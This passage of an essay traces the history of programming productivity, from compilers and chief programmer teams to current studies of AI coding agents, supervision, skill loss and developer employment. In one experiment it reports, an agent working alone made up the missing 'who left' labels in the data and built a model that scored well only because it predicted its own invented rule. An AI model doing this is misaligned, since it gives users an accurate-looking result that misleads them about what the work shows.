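The programmer Brad Cox disputed this argument in a 1990 article, "There Is a Silver Bullet", which promised that object-oriented programming, a way of building software from self-contained parts, would bring about an industrial revolution. Ensmenger and Aspray place object-oriented programming in a long series of proposed cures for late and faulty software, which also includes new ways of organising staff, such as the chief programmer teams of the 1970s. Object-oriented programming became standard in industry and universities, but it was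 still programmers who used it.

### Programmers and developers in official statistics

US statistics treat computer programmers and software developers as separate occupations, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Officially, a programmer writes code to someone else's design, while a software developer works out what users need, designs the program and builds it.

In 2000 roughly 700,000 full-time employees were programmers and about the same number were developers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*. By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers. Their combined number had grown by about half, from 1.4 million to 2.1 million, while the number of programmers had fallen by almost 40%.

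These figures support both the optimists and the pessimists. Demand for software grew enough to add about a million developer jobs, more than three times the number of programmer jobs lost. But programmers, whose work was mainly execution, did lose jobs, and the totals do not show how many of them became developers. Some may have stayed with the same employer and received a new title as they took on more design. Companies also moved a good deal of routine coding abroad in those years, so better tools can't explain the whole decline.

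The official counts for 2024 are 121,200 programmers and about 1.7 million developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics redrew its categories after 2019, and the newer counts appear to come from a different series, so the figures do not mean that 300,000 programmers lost their jobs in five years.

The lecturer who collected these figures concludes, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that tools take over writing code while people keep making the decisions. The decline in programmers' jobs fits that conclusion, but it is less clear that the next tool will also leave the decisions to people.

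### How coding agents differ from compilers

Each FORTRAN statement has one meaning, and a compiler turns the same program into the same instructions every time. When customers found faults in the first compiler in 1957, Backus's group traced the cause of each one and sent correction cards to every computer centre. Programmers could eventually stop checking the machine code, and today very few ever look at it.

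A request in English can have many meanings. Mohammadi and colleagues describe one gap between what a user means and what the user writes, and another between what the user writes and how the AI interprets it. An agent may also make a mistake one day and not the next, so correcting it once does not protect the next user. Checking agents' work could keep experienced engineers busy, whereas compilers never created a lasting need to check their output.

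An agent's flexibility also lets it take over much more of the job. When staff at a Westinghouse site tried out the first FORTRAN compiler, it rejected their test program because of a missing comma. A compiler cannot supply what the programmer left out, but a coding agent can fill in missing details, choose how to store the data and divide the program into parts. Brooks would have counted much of that as essential work. His limit on productivity applies only to tools that leave essential work to people, as COBOL, fourth-generation languages and CASE tools did.

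In 2023 Mohammadi and colleagues expected AI to be useful mainly for small programs and variations on familiar ones, because people find it hard to write a complete and precise specification of anything larger. Coding agents have since become far more capable and can work without a complete specification. An engineer can look at a working version, say what is wrong with it and ask for another. The engineer still decides what counts as wrong, but no longer has to foresee every detail.

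### The part played by cheaper computers

Programming also grew because computers became cheaper. According to Ensmenger and Aspray, by the mid-1960s falling hardware costs were letting companies use computers for more and larger jobs, which needed more and larger programs. Cheaper computers and better languages both lower the cost of solving a problem, but only better languages reduce the amount of programming each job needs.

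Suppose that solving a problem costs $100, half for the computer and half for programming, and that the price elasticity of demand is 1. The table shows what happens to the total amount of work for programmers.

| Change | Cost per problem | Problems solved | Programming work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer costs fall by 90% | $55.00 | +82% | +82% |
| A new language cuts programming by 75% | $62.50 | +60% | −60% |
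| Both happen together | $17.50 | +471% | +43% |

Programmers would have gained more work without the powerful new language, although someone who saw it arrive as computers became cheaper and the profession grew might conclude that it had created the jobs. If demand is more elastic, the language can add work instead. At an elasticity of 2, programming work would more than triple with cheaper computers alone and grow about eightfold with both changes. The profession would have grown in either case, so its growth does not show whether the language added or reduced work.

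Cheaper computers are unlikely to help programmers as much in future as they did in the past. By the end of the 1960s, software development already took up most of the budget at a typical computer centre. If the computer accounts for 5% of a project's cost, making it free lowers the price by only 5%. New kinds of device can still create demand for software, as personal computers and smartphones did. Otherwise, new work has to come mainly from cheaper programming, which adds jobs only if buyers purchase much more software when the price falls.

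## Chief programmer teams and the fear of deskilling in the 1970s

As software came to dominate computing budgets, companies tried reorganising their programmers as well as giving them better tools. At IBM, Harlan Mills proposed building each project around one excellent programmer, with everyone else supporting that person. Companies tried this in the 1970s, and one engineer can now direct several coding agents in much the same way. Critics thought such teams would turn most programmers into cheap, replaceable labour.

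### One expert and a support staff

F. Terry Baker, who in 1972 described IBM's first trial of a chief programmer team, thought companies were wasting their best programmers. Typical projects relied on people with only a few years' experience, while the experts had moved into management and no longer had time to write programs. Programmers also did a lot of clerical work, such as punching corrections onto cards and filing the results of test runs.

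In the chief programmer team that Mills described in a 1971 report, a senior programmer designs the system, writes its most critical code, and specifies and integrates everything else. A backup programmer, also senior, follows the work closely enough to take over. A librarian, who may be a secretary with some technical training, maintains the code and test results. Specialists join when the project needs them. Mills compared the chief to a surgeon, whose team helps with one operation instead of performing separate parts of it.

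The team also followed strict rules for writing code. Structured programming limits a program to a few simple patterns, such as doing steps in order, choosing between two steps or repeating a step, so that people can read it from top to bottom. In top-down development, programmers first write the code that controls the whole system, test it with dummy parts, then replace the dummies with real parts.

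Many people in the industry already believed that a few programmers were far better than the rest. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) describes a widely quoted study of only twelve people, in which an excellent programmer's code was 26 times as efficient as an average colleague's. Even a much smaller difference would make it wasteful for the best programmer to do clerical work such as filing printouts.

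### Brooks's surgical team

Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, expanded the team to ten people. The surgeon has great talent and ten years' experience, and the copilot knows all the code but has no responsibility for it. An administrator manages money, staff and office space, and an editor improves the surgeon's documentation. The administrator and the editor each have a secretary. A program clerk keeps the records, a toolsmith builds software tools, a tester prepares test cases, and a "language lawyer" knows the obscure features of the programming language.

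In an ordinary pair, two equal programmers divide the program and have to negotiate wherever their parts meet. In Brooks's team, the surgeon and copilot both know the whole program, and the surgeon settles any disagreement. This structure also reduces coordination. Ten people who all have to consult one another form 45 pairs, while nine assistants who each deal mainly with the surgeon need about nine links. On a project with 200 people, the 20 surgeons form 190 pairs, compared with 19,900 among all the staff. Brooks added that a project of this size would also need one architect to design the whole system.

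Brooks had seen a large team design software while managing IBM's operating system OS/360. A manager with ten good designers offered to write its specifications in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. Another manager, who had 150 programmers with nothing else to do, promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150, who also finished three months late, and he estimated that their incoherent design added a year of debugging. He could not test how the ten designers would have done, but he became convinced that a design should come from one person or a very small number of people who agree.

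Brooks admitted that this created an aristocracy, which he thought needed "no apology". He argued that it did not leave everyone else with dull work, because deciding how to build what the architect has specified also takes creativity. That defence applies better to the programmers on a large project than to the clerk and the secretaries.

### The New York Times project

IBM tested Mills's idea between 1969 and 1971 on an information bank for the *New York Times*. The system let journalists search an index of articles, read summaries on a screen and view full articles through cameras pointed at microfiche. It served 64 terminals in the building and up to 120 outside lines. Baker's figures show how the work was divided:

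| Role | Months of work |
|---|---|
| Chief programmer | 24 |
| Backup programmer | 23 |
| Systems analyst, who also programmed | 27 |
| Five other programmers | 32.5 |
| Project manager | 11 |
| Programming technician, who worked as librarian | 5.5 |
| Secretary | 9 |
| Total | 132 |

The chief, the backup and the analyst did more than half of the work. Four of the five other programmers worked less than five months each. The chief spent half of his time designing, writing and testing individual parts of the program, and only three and a half months on management.

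The team produced 83,324 lines of code, or about 7,600 lines per person per year, counting the manager and the secretary. Brooks cites about 1,000 statements per person per year for industrial teams. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since a statement can take up several lines and Baker classed more than a third of the lines as easy. The subsystem that maintained the files had no errors in its acceptance test or in more than a year of operation afterwards. Five weeks of tests on the rest of the system found only fairly small errors, mostly in the newest code.

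These results were impressive, but they do not show that the chief programmer team caused them. Nobody gave the same job to an ordinary team. IBM put very capable people on the project and introduced the new team, the librarian, structured programming and top-down development all at once. Brooks himself called it a single, small-scale test. The system also seems to have had problems after an early release, according to *A Matched Project Evaluation of Modern Programming Practices* (Milliman and Curtis, 1980).

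IBM's later figures suggest that the coding methods may have mattered more than the team. Baker's *Organizing for Structured Programming* compares similar work on two space programmes. Programmers on ground-support simulations for Apollo used none of the new methods and produced 1,161 bytes of new code per person-month. On Skylab they used a library kept by a librarian, structured programming and top-down development, and produced 3,756. Baker does not list chief programmer teams among the methods they used. Some of the gain may have come from having done similar work before, although a different Skylab group that used only the library was less productive than its Apollo predecessor.

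Milliman and Curtis ran a more careful test for the US Air Force. They compared two programs from the same missile-launch system, one built by a chief programmer team using the new methods and the other built conventionally. The first project took less effort and produced better software, but its output per person-month was only typical of similar-sized projects elsewhere. With only two projects, Milliman and Curtis couldn't tell which of the new methods had helped, or whether the methods explained the difference. The chief's role had also changed, because the backup programmer wrote 80% of the code.

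### Which work suited a central expert

*The Effect of Programming Team Structures on Programming Tasks* (Mantei, 1981) compared the chief programmer team with its opposite, the "egoless" team proposed by Gerald Weinberg. In an egoless team, up to ten programmers check one another's code, decide by consensus and take turns leading. Mantei used experiments on small groups to predict which tasks each structure would suit.

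| Feature of the task | Better for a centralised team | Better for a decentralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Simple | Hard |
| Parts of the program | Easy to separate | Closely connected |
| Duration | Short | Long |
| Deadline | Strict | Flexible |
| Contact with users | Little | A lot |

Centralised groups finished sooner in the experiments and exchanged about half as many messages. But all their information flows to one person, who can be overwhelmed. Morale is lower, which matters on long projects because unhappy people leave. Members also tend to send good news up the hierarchy, so a chief may hear too late that the design has a problem. Mantei is inconsistent about software that must not fail. She writes that centralised groups do well at it, and then that they probably should never do it where a simple mistake could be disastrous.

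Mantei's recommendation for hard problems conflicts with Brooks's belief that one mind should design a system. In the experiments, groups found more and better solutions than individuals, but most of the participants were students working on short tasks. A large program also has to stay coherent for years, which short tasks cannot test. She acknowledged that nobody had tried her recommendations in real software development.

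### Kraft's warning

Many managers had their own reasons to want closer control over programmers. According to Ensmenger, programmers in the 1960s were young, highly paid and hard to replace, and they often made decisions that had belonged to department managers. One business-school student complained in 1965 that executives had "let the 'computer boys' take over." The consulting firm McKinsey advised companies to put managers back in charge. At a NATO conference in 1968, Douglas McIlroy proposed making software from mass-produced components. Ensmenger thinks much of the talk about a "software crisis" was also a struggle over authority at work.

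The sociologist Philip Kraft took the programmers' side in *Programmers and Managers* (1977), which was based on interviews. *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, a column by Robert Glass in Communications of the ACM, sets out Kraft's argument. Kraft argued that structured programming limited the patterns a programmer could use, and that ready-made modules left less code to write. Both, in his view, made it easier for managers to split the craft into routine jobs and control the people who did them. He considered the chief programmer team the most "hierarchialized, and status-bound" way of organising work in the industrial world, but accepted that the inventors of these methods hadn't meant to deskill anyone. Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer, made a similar case in 1979.

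Baker's own account partly supports Kraft. He describes the library as a management tool as much as a convenience for programmers, and says the librarian answers mainly to management. He also warns that when senior people design everything in detail at the start, programmers who join later find the remaining work fairly trivial and may lose morale. His remedy was to leave some of the design for them.

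But a chief programmer team is an odd way for managers to free themselves from programmers, because it makes the company depend more on the chief even as it makes most of the staff easier to replace.

Glass argues that most of Kraft's and Greenbaum's predictions were wrong. Object-oriented programming displaced structured programming as the industry's favoured approach, and nobody considers it deskilling. Programs grew more complex, and managers never made maintaining them routine. Ensmenger adds that programmers raised their status. On ENIAC, an early American computer, women held low-status jobs as "coders" who were supposed to write out other people's plans, but they often had to rework the mathematics to finish. Programming later became one of the best-paid office jobs, and people came to associate it with men.

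Kraft may have understood what managers wanted but overestimated their ability to get it. Employers who were short of programmers could not easily push them into worse jobs, and it was hard to separate planning a program from writing it. Kraft had expected the routine work of coding other people's designs to spread, but the number of Americans officially employed to do it fell after 2000.

### Why chief programmer teams stayed rare

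IBM promoted chief programmer teams to its customers, and IBM's *Improved Programming Technologies* (1974) lists them among six "still evolving" techniques. EDP Analyzer's *Using Some New Programming Techniques* (1977) describes how companies were using them. After studying the techniques for six months, a group at the aerospace company TRW rejected chief programmer teams as the least used and conceptually the weakest. Mellon Bank was happy with its own version, in which a top programmer led each project without a librarian. Only one of the companies followed IBM's model closely, and even there the chief did not have to be the best programmer. In most versions, the chief had become a designer who wrote the specifications and reviewed other people's work.

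EDP Analyzer found that the main danger was choosing the wrong chief. Mantei cites the consultant Edward Yourdon, who considered the teams impractical because there were so few true chief programmers. The design also doubled the demand for them, because Baker insisted that the backup be the chief's equal. A team of eight therefore needed two people of that standard. People disliked the backup job, partly because the name suggested second-best. Even good chiefs could lose their programming time to customers and staff problems.

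The teams were also too small for many projects. Baker found that a chief and backup could not properly supervise many more than eight people, who could write perhaps 20,000 lines in their first year and 30,000 to 40,000 a year after that. Larger systems needed several teams, and so more chiefs. Most companies kept some form of ordinary hierarchy. A common version, which Mantei also examined, had a project leader directing senior programmers who each managed a few juniors.

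### Coding agents as the support staff

Coding agents can do many of the jobs in Brooks's team, such as writing test cases, drafting documentation, building small tools and answering questions about a programming language. As Northeastern University's *The Surgical Team* points out, version control systems had already replaced the program clerk by recording every change to the code. Agents also write the program itself, so an engineer can have much of a surgical team's help without hiring nine people.

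Agents remove several of the old obstacles because they don't mind being second-best or quit over dull work, and the engineer doesn't have to manage their pay or careers. Kraft feared that managers would give routine programming to cheaper people, who would then have worse jobs. When agents do that work, fewer people have to do dull jobs, and the worry becomes that fewer can earn a living from it.

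The shortage of chiefs is harder to solve. Someone still has to design a coherent system and notice when part of it is wrong. The Air Force project suggests that a chief can leave most of the coding to others, but on that project a senior programmer who understood the whole system wrote the code. Baker's limit of eight people was based on how much work a chief and backup could supervise. AI agents can produce far more code than a small team, so one person may run out of capacity to supervise sooner, unless automated tests can do most of the checking.

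A company may also depend more on one person than it did with a human team. Mills's design ensured that at least two people understood the program, while an engineer working alone with agents has no backup. If that engineer leaves, a replacement can ask an agent to explain the code, but the agent may have no record of why the engineer rejected another design or what a customer said in a meeting. A second engineer would reduce the risk but require another scarce expert.

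Finding successors may be the hardest problem to fix. Baker treated the backup job as training for the next chief, following the rule that every manager should prepare a replacement. Real surgical teams include trainees who operate under supervision, but none of the other eight people in Brooks's team was learning to be the surgeon. The lack of trainees did little damage in the 1970s, because most projects had ordinary teams where juniors learned by doing routine work. If engineers with agents replace those teams, companies will have to train their future chiefs some other way.

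## What happens when engineers delegate work to AI

Engineers now delegate to coding agents much of the work that chief programmers once gave to their teams, and the three views of where AI leads imply different results. On the hopeful view, agents should produce far more code but only somewhat more finished software, because people still decide what to build and still deliver it, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich. People who expect the professions to shrink predict that finished output per engineer will rise sharply too, and that supervisors will need less expertise as tests and other AI systems take over the checking. If AI makes experts more valuable at juniors' expense, experienced engineers should supervise agents much better than novices do, and novices who delegate should learn little.

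### Measuring the gain in speed

Early trials had conflicting results. Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that those using an AI tool that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks, with larger gains for juniors. In a smaller trial in early 2025, experienced developers working on open-source projects took 19% longer when they could use AI, according to METR (2026), the nonprofit research group that ran the trial. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

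METR began a new trial in August 2025 with better AI tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no time saved.

In February 2026 METR concluded that its experimental design no longer worked, because people who rely on AI avoid experiments that take it away. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish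 in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no gain. Because of this kind of selection, METR thinks its new figures probably understate the speedup, but it can't say by how much.

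Timing the tasks had also become difficult because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, trials in which everyone does the same tasks, and records of how developers use AI in their normal work.

Asking developers how long their work would have taken without AI tends to overstate the gain. Epoch AI points out that nobody would have written some agent-written code by hand, because it would not have been worth the effort. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, it therefore asked how much more value they created with AI, as well as about speed. For example, a researcher might use an agent to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of 20. If the dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of the researcher's usual work, the researcher has built it 20 times faster but has only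 doubled the value of that hour.

### Microsoft's rollout of coding agents

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) avoided the problem of forbidding AI by studying engineers who chose to use it. In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The researchers counted merged pull requests, which are proposed changes accepted into the shared program. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

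The researchers compared engineers who used either agent in the first full week of January with colleagues who never did. They estimated how much the first group would have merged without the agents, based on how the two groups' output had moved together over the previous fifteen months. Over the next four months, the first group merged 24% more than that estimate. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

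The engineers already had AI autocomplete, chat and agents inside their code editors, so the 24% came on top of whatever those tools had added. When the researchers ran the same calculation as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found almost no effect, which makes it less likely that the adopters were already speeding up. But something else, such as a product launch, could have affected the adopters in early 2026.

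The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more. The type of work may explain some of this difference, since an engineer with many small, routine changes to make has more reason to use an agent.

Junior engineers were slightly less likely than mid-level ones to try Copilot CLI, but those who used the agents had larger gains in merged pull requests. Very senior managers also gained more than mid-level engineers. These results do not fit the idea that experts gain the most output from AI. However, merged pull requests do not measure quality or the time that senior colleagues spend reviewing juniors' code.

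In a survey after a training event, one Microsoft developer said agents suited senior people who could break up a job and review the pieces, and doubted that juniors could use them as effectively. A second developer, who was senior, often needed five to ten rounds of clarification with an agent and then several more to fix errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, which the developer spent reviewing other people's code or attending meetings, so even a slow agent can save a senior engineer time.

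Open-source projects that adopted agents in 2025 had less consistent gains. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared 518 such projects with similar ones that had not adopted agents. Where agents were the first detectable AI tool, developers committed 36% more code changes a month. Where a project already used AI inside its code editors, the average gain was only 3%, and activity had fallen below the expected level six months later. Microsoft's results may differ because its engineers used newer tools, or because they were measured individually instead of as whole projects.

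Agents also made the code harder to follow in both groups of projects. A standard measure of how difficult code is for a person to understand rose by about 39%, and automatic checkers raised about 18% more warnings. Some projects were already diverging from their comparison group before they adopted agents, so agents may not account for all of the increase. If later changes take longer because the code is more complicated, the faster merging measured over four months will overstate the long-run gain.

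### More code than finished software

After a pull request is merged, more work remains before people can use the software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, from writing code to releasing a product. Developers save related changes as a commit, submit one or more commits as a pull request, and eventually publish a numbered version of the program, called a release.

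The researchers compared developers who adopted AI tools with others who had been similarly active a year earlier. A comparison group from the same year would have included many people who used AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools. Interactive agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents work on a task independently and return a pull request.

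| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autocomplete and both kinds of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Interactive agents increased lines of code more than eightfold but releases by only 20%. With all the tools combined, developers changed 17 times as many lines and published 30% more releases. Part of the gap exists because agents write longer code than people do. Longer code can't explain all of it, because the gain in releases is also smaller than the gain in commits.

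Commits rose most among the developers who had been least active. Interactive agents more than tripled their commits, compared with a 62% rise for the most active quarter. Many of the least active developers probably code only occasionally, so this result is better evidence of how agents affect people with little time than people with little skill.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a formula in which each stage needs both the work coming from the stage before and some human effort. Using the values they fitted to the autocomplete results, and setting both inputs to 1 before AI, a stage's output is

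output = (0.75 × incoming work^−3 + 0.25 × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

If incoming work doubles and people put in no more effort, output rises by 43%. If incoming work rises tenfold, output rises by 59%, and further increases add almost nothing because people can't handle any more. Over the five steps from lines of code to releases, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

Agents have already done better than that, probably because they now help with some of the later stages, such as testing code and preparing pull requests. The researchers consider the formula highly simplified, but it shows why writing code faster has had so little effect on releases. Most of the delay now comes when someone has to review a change, fit it into the rest of the program and decide that it is ready. This supports the hopeful view that engineers still do much of the work. But the gain in releases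 has grown with each generation of tools, so agents may be starting to take over those stages too.

The study covers only public projects, not the software companies write for themselves. Its adopters started using agents in 2025, and Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model that November. More recent models may have narrowed the gap between code and releases.

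Part of the delay may come from users. About 100,000 new apps a month were appearing in Apple's App Store by April 2026, up from 30,000–50,000 between 2023 and early 2025. But each month's new apps together attracted no more ratings than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people just haven't found them. Either way, easier coding has not yet led people to use new apps more. Narayanan and Kapoor expected limited room for growth in consumer apps, and the study doesn't cover business software, where they expect more.

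### One engineer in place of a team

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how an engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco used four AI agents to build a platform for digital signatures. One agent gathered requirements, another wrote specifications, and two wrote code. The bank had planned for four people to work on the project for 18 weeks, a total of 72 person-weeks. The engineer finished in nine weeks, though other staff also did some checking and approving.

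The engineer accepted 90% of the AI's code without major changes, and testers found one defect after a feature had passed its checks. But each piece of work took 15 to 20 days to get through the bank's process, even as the engineer's output rose. The wait depended on approval dates, accessibility checks and handovers to other teams, which the agents could not speed up.

The engineer had more than eight years' experience, including four with the bank's systems. Much of the rework came from undocumented rules about how the older systems exchanged data, and the researchers concluded that the engineer's knowledge replaced the checks teammates would have provided. The project is a single case, the savings figure depends on the bank's own plan, and the engineer helped collect the data. It is therefore better evidence that such an arrangement can work than of how often it does.

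### Rewriting programs with agents

Some of the largest gains so far have come from translating existing programs into another programming language. Jarred Sumner describes one such translation in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun, which he created, runs JavaScript programs and consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. One engineer supervising Claude translated it in 11 days into Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also owns Bun.

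GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). That is about 7,500 lines a day, roughly what each member of the chief programmer team at the *New York Times* wrote in a year. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

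Agents are especially well suited to rewriting software because the old program already shows what the new one should do. An agent can translate one part, run the old tests on it, compare the results of the two versions and correct any differences. Nobody has to ask customers what they want or redo most of the design.

If AI agents take over the 12 hours of execution in an engineer's 40-hour week, the engineer's output rises by at most 43%. If a rewrite needs 36 hours of execution for every 4 hours of human decisions and checking, the same agents make the engineer ten times as productive on that rewrite. The speed of a rewrite is therefore a poor guide to how fast an engineer with agents could build a new product.

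Even in a rewrite, the checking depends on how good the tests are. If the new version of Bun was about as long as the old one, the agents produced almost 49,000 lines a day. One person reading for ten hours a day would have had to get through about 80 lines a minute, which is too fast for close review. Errors in behaviour that the tests don't cover could go unnoticed, so the supervisor needs to know the program well enough to see where the tests are weak.

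A rewrite led by one engineer adds work only if the company would not otherwise have paid a team to do it, as with the legal project that Wingens's firm won by cutting its price.

### How experts and novices supervise agents

Extra output is worth less if its errors go unnoticed. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists the same AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. A large software company had used the same task to assess job applicants, giving them several days.

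The data did not record who had left, and this was stated in the instructions. An agent working alone usually made up the missing information from the rest of the data. For example, it might mark people with few meetings as leavers, then train a model to predict who was marked from their number of meetings. Such a model can score over 90%, but only because it has recovered the agent's own rule, so it cannot show who will really leave.

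Ma and colleagues report that the eight participants with the most data-science expertise tended to explore the data, split up the problem and correct the agent's method. Novices more often pasted in the whole task and accepted the result.

The novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete on average, while the experts' was slightly more valid. Experts also understood their own work much better, scoring 51% on questions about it compared with 22% for novices. Two designers scored zero on understanding despite handing in work that looked complete.

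But experts often missed the main error, which was building a model that predicted the agent's own rule. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 made this error without noticing, including four experts. The only two participants who recognised or deliberately avoided the problem were experienced data scientists. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of these three gave the work to several agents, ran out of time before reading the results, and told the researchers, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

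Asking AI to check the work didn't solve the problem either. Two novices had agents review their work, and both handed in complete work, but neither found the error. People who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their results were no better than anyone else's.

The experiment is too small to measure how much expertise helps, and the short deadline put people who worked carefully at a disadvantage. Still, it weakens the idea that AI makes expert checking valuable, since clients have little reason to pay for checks that miss important errors. The experts who did best got involved early enough to question how the data was put together, rather than inspecting only the finished product.

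Developers' behaviour on GitHub also suggests that experience affects checking. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied 9,427 pull requests written by agents up to August 2025. They defined core developers as the fifth of developers who had written or reviewed the largest share of their project's changes. Other developers were more likely to accept an agent's work without running automated tests. Core developers used agents more for documentation and testing, and more often suggested a different solution when reviewing agents' code. Both groups usually accepted agents' code without changing it.

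Core developers know their project well but are not necessarily better programmers, so the difference may come from knowing what could break or from feeling responsible for the project. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, looked at 25,264 pull requests by agents from May to July 2025 and found that a single person usually oversaw each one. If that person misses a mistake, there is often no second reviewer to catch it.

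### Whether supervisors keep their skills

Supervising an agent can leave people with a weaker understanding of the code than writing it would. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half of the assigned tools were agents that edited the code directly. The others were chatbots that gave only short, general examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

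Students who used agents finished sooner and met more of the requirements than those who used a chatbot, but they did much worse when asked how their own code worked. All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. Those who had started with agents did slightly better, because they began with more complete programs. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had started with the chatbot did better.

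With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced first versions as good as those of students who knew a lot, but they understood their code less. An employer who judged only the finished game could not have told the two groups apart. Students who pasted in the instructions or accepted every change automatically tended to understand the least. The agent used an older model. A newer one might write clearer code or explain it better, but it would also give students less reason to read the code.

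In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn a new skill while using AI. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to use a software library that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. On a test afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the group without AI scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill programmers would need to supervise AI.

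Scores depended heavily on how participants used the assistant. Those who had it write most of the code generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas or questioned the code it gave them scored 65% or more. Ma and colleagues similarly found that the participants who understood their work best had steered the agent or asked it questions, but these participants also finished less of the task. A company that rewards only fast delivery therefore encourages its staff to use AI in the ways that teach them the least.

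These experiments are consistent with the fear that juniors will lose the work they learn from, but they lasted a few hours at most and mainly tested students and less experienced programmers. They can't show whether an engineer with twenty years' experience loses the ability to spot mistakes after several years of mostly reading agents' summaries. Engineers may keep that ability if they still do some of the difficult work themselves. Finding out whether they do would require testing them without AI over a long period, and METR has had trouble finding developers who will work without it for even a single study.

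## What employment data show for developers and young professionals

An experiment that lasts a few hours can't show how many engineers companies will want to employ. Payrolls, surveys and job advertisements give a better idea, and the three views predict different patterns in them. If cheaper work creates enough new demand, the number of developers should keep growing. If the professions need fewer people, output per developer should start to grow faster than software output, and the number of developers should fall. If experts gain and juniors lose out, the total number of developers could rise or fall, but employment of juniors should fall behind that of senior staff.

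### More developers, but slower growth

The optimists have so far been right about the total number of developers. By Bessen's count, the number of American developers reached a record in February 2026, over 400,000 higher than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Bessen's finding that software output has grown faster than output per developer shows only that the number of developers has risen. He calculates output per developer by dividing the value of US software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of developers, so output must grow faster than output per developer whenever that number rises. The finding does not show that AI created the jobs or that there would have been fewer without it.

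Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve, tried to estimate in *AI and Coder Employment* how many coders there would have been without ChatGPT. They used a monthly survey of American households and counted as coders everyone in occupations where programming is an important skill, including software developers, programmers, web developers, and database and network administrators. This group made up about 3.7% of American workers in 2022, or 5.8 million people. Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards.

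Some of that slowdown may have nothing to do with AI. About a third of coders work for firms that design computer systems, mostly under contract, and those firms might have stopped growing in 2022 for other reasons. A firm that loses customers usually needs fewer coders, salespeople and accountants in roughly the same proportions, whereas a tool that does coders' work reduces coders' share of jobs. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how coder employment would have changed if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry, and treated only the difference between that figure and actual employment as specific to coders.

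Suppose 60 coders work in software firms and 40 in banks. If the software firms' other staff grow by 5% and the banks' don't grow, the benchmark is 103 coders. If there are only 100, coder employment is about 3% below the benchmark, a gap that industry growth doesn't explain. If the software firms' other staff had shrunk by 5% instead, the benchmark would be 97, and a fall to 97 coders would not be evidence of an effect from AI.

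Before ChatGPT, coder employment was already falling behind the benchmark by about 1% a year. Since then it has fallen behind by about 4.2% a year, a slowdown of about 3 percentage points beyond what industry trends would predict. Over three years, that amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many of these people found other work. Some may now be managers who write code with AI. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that AI created elsewhere.

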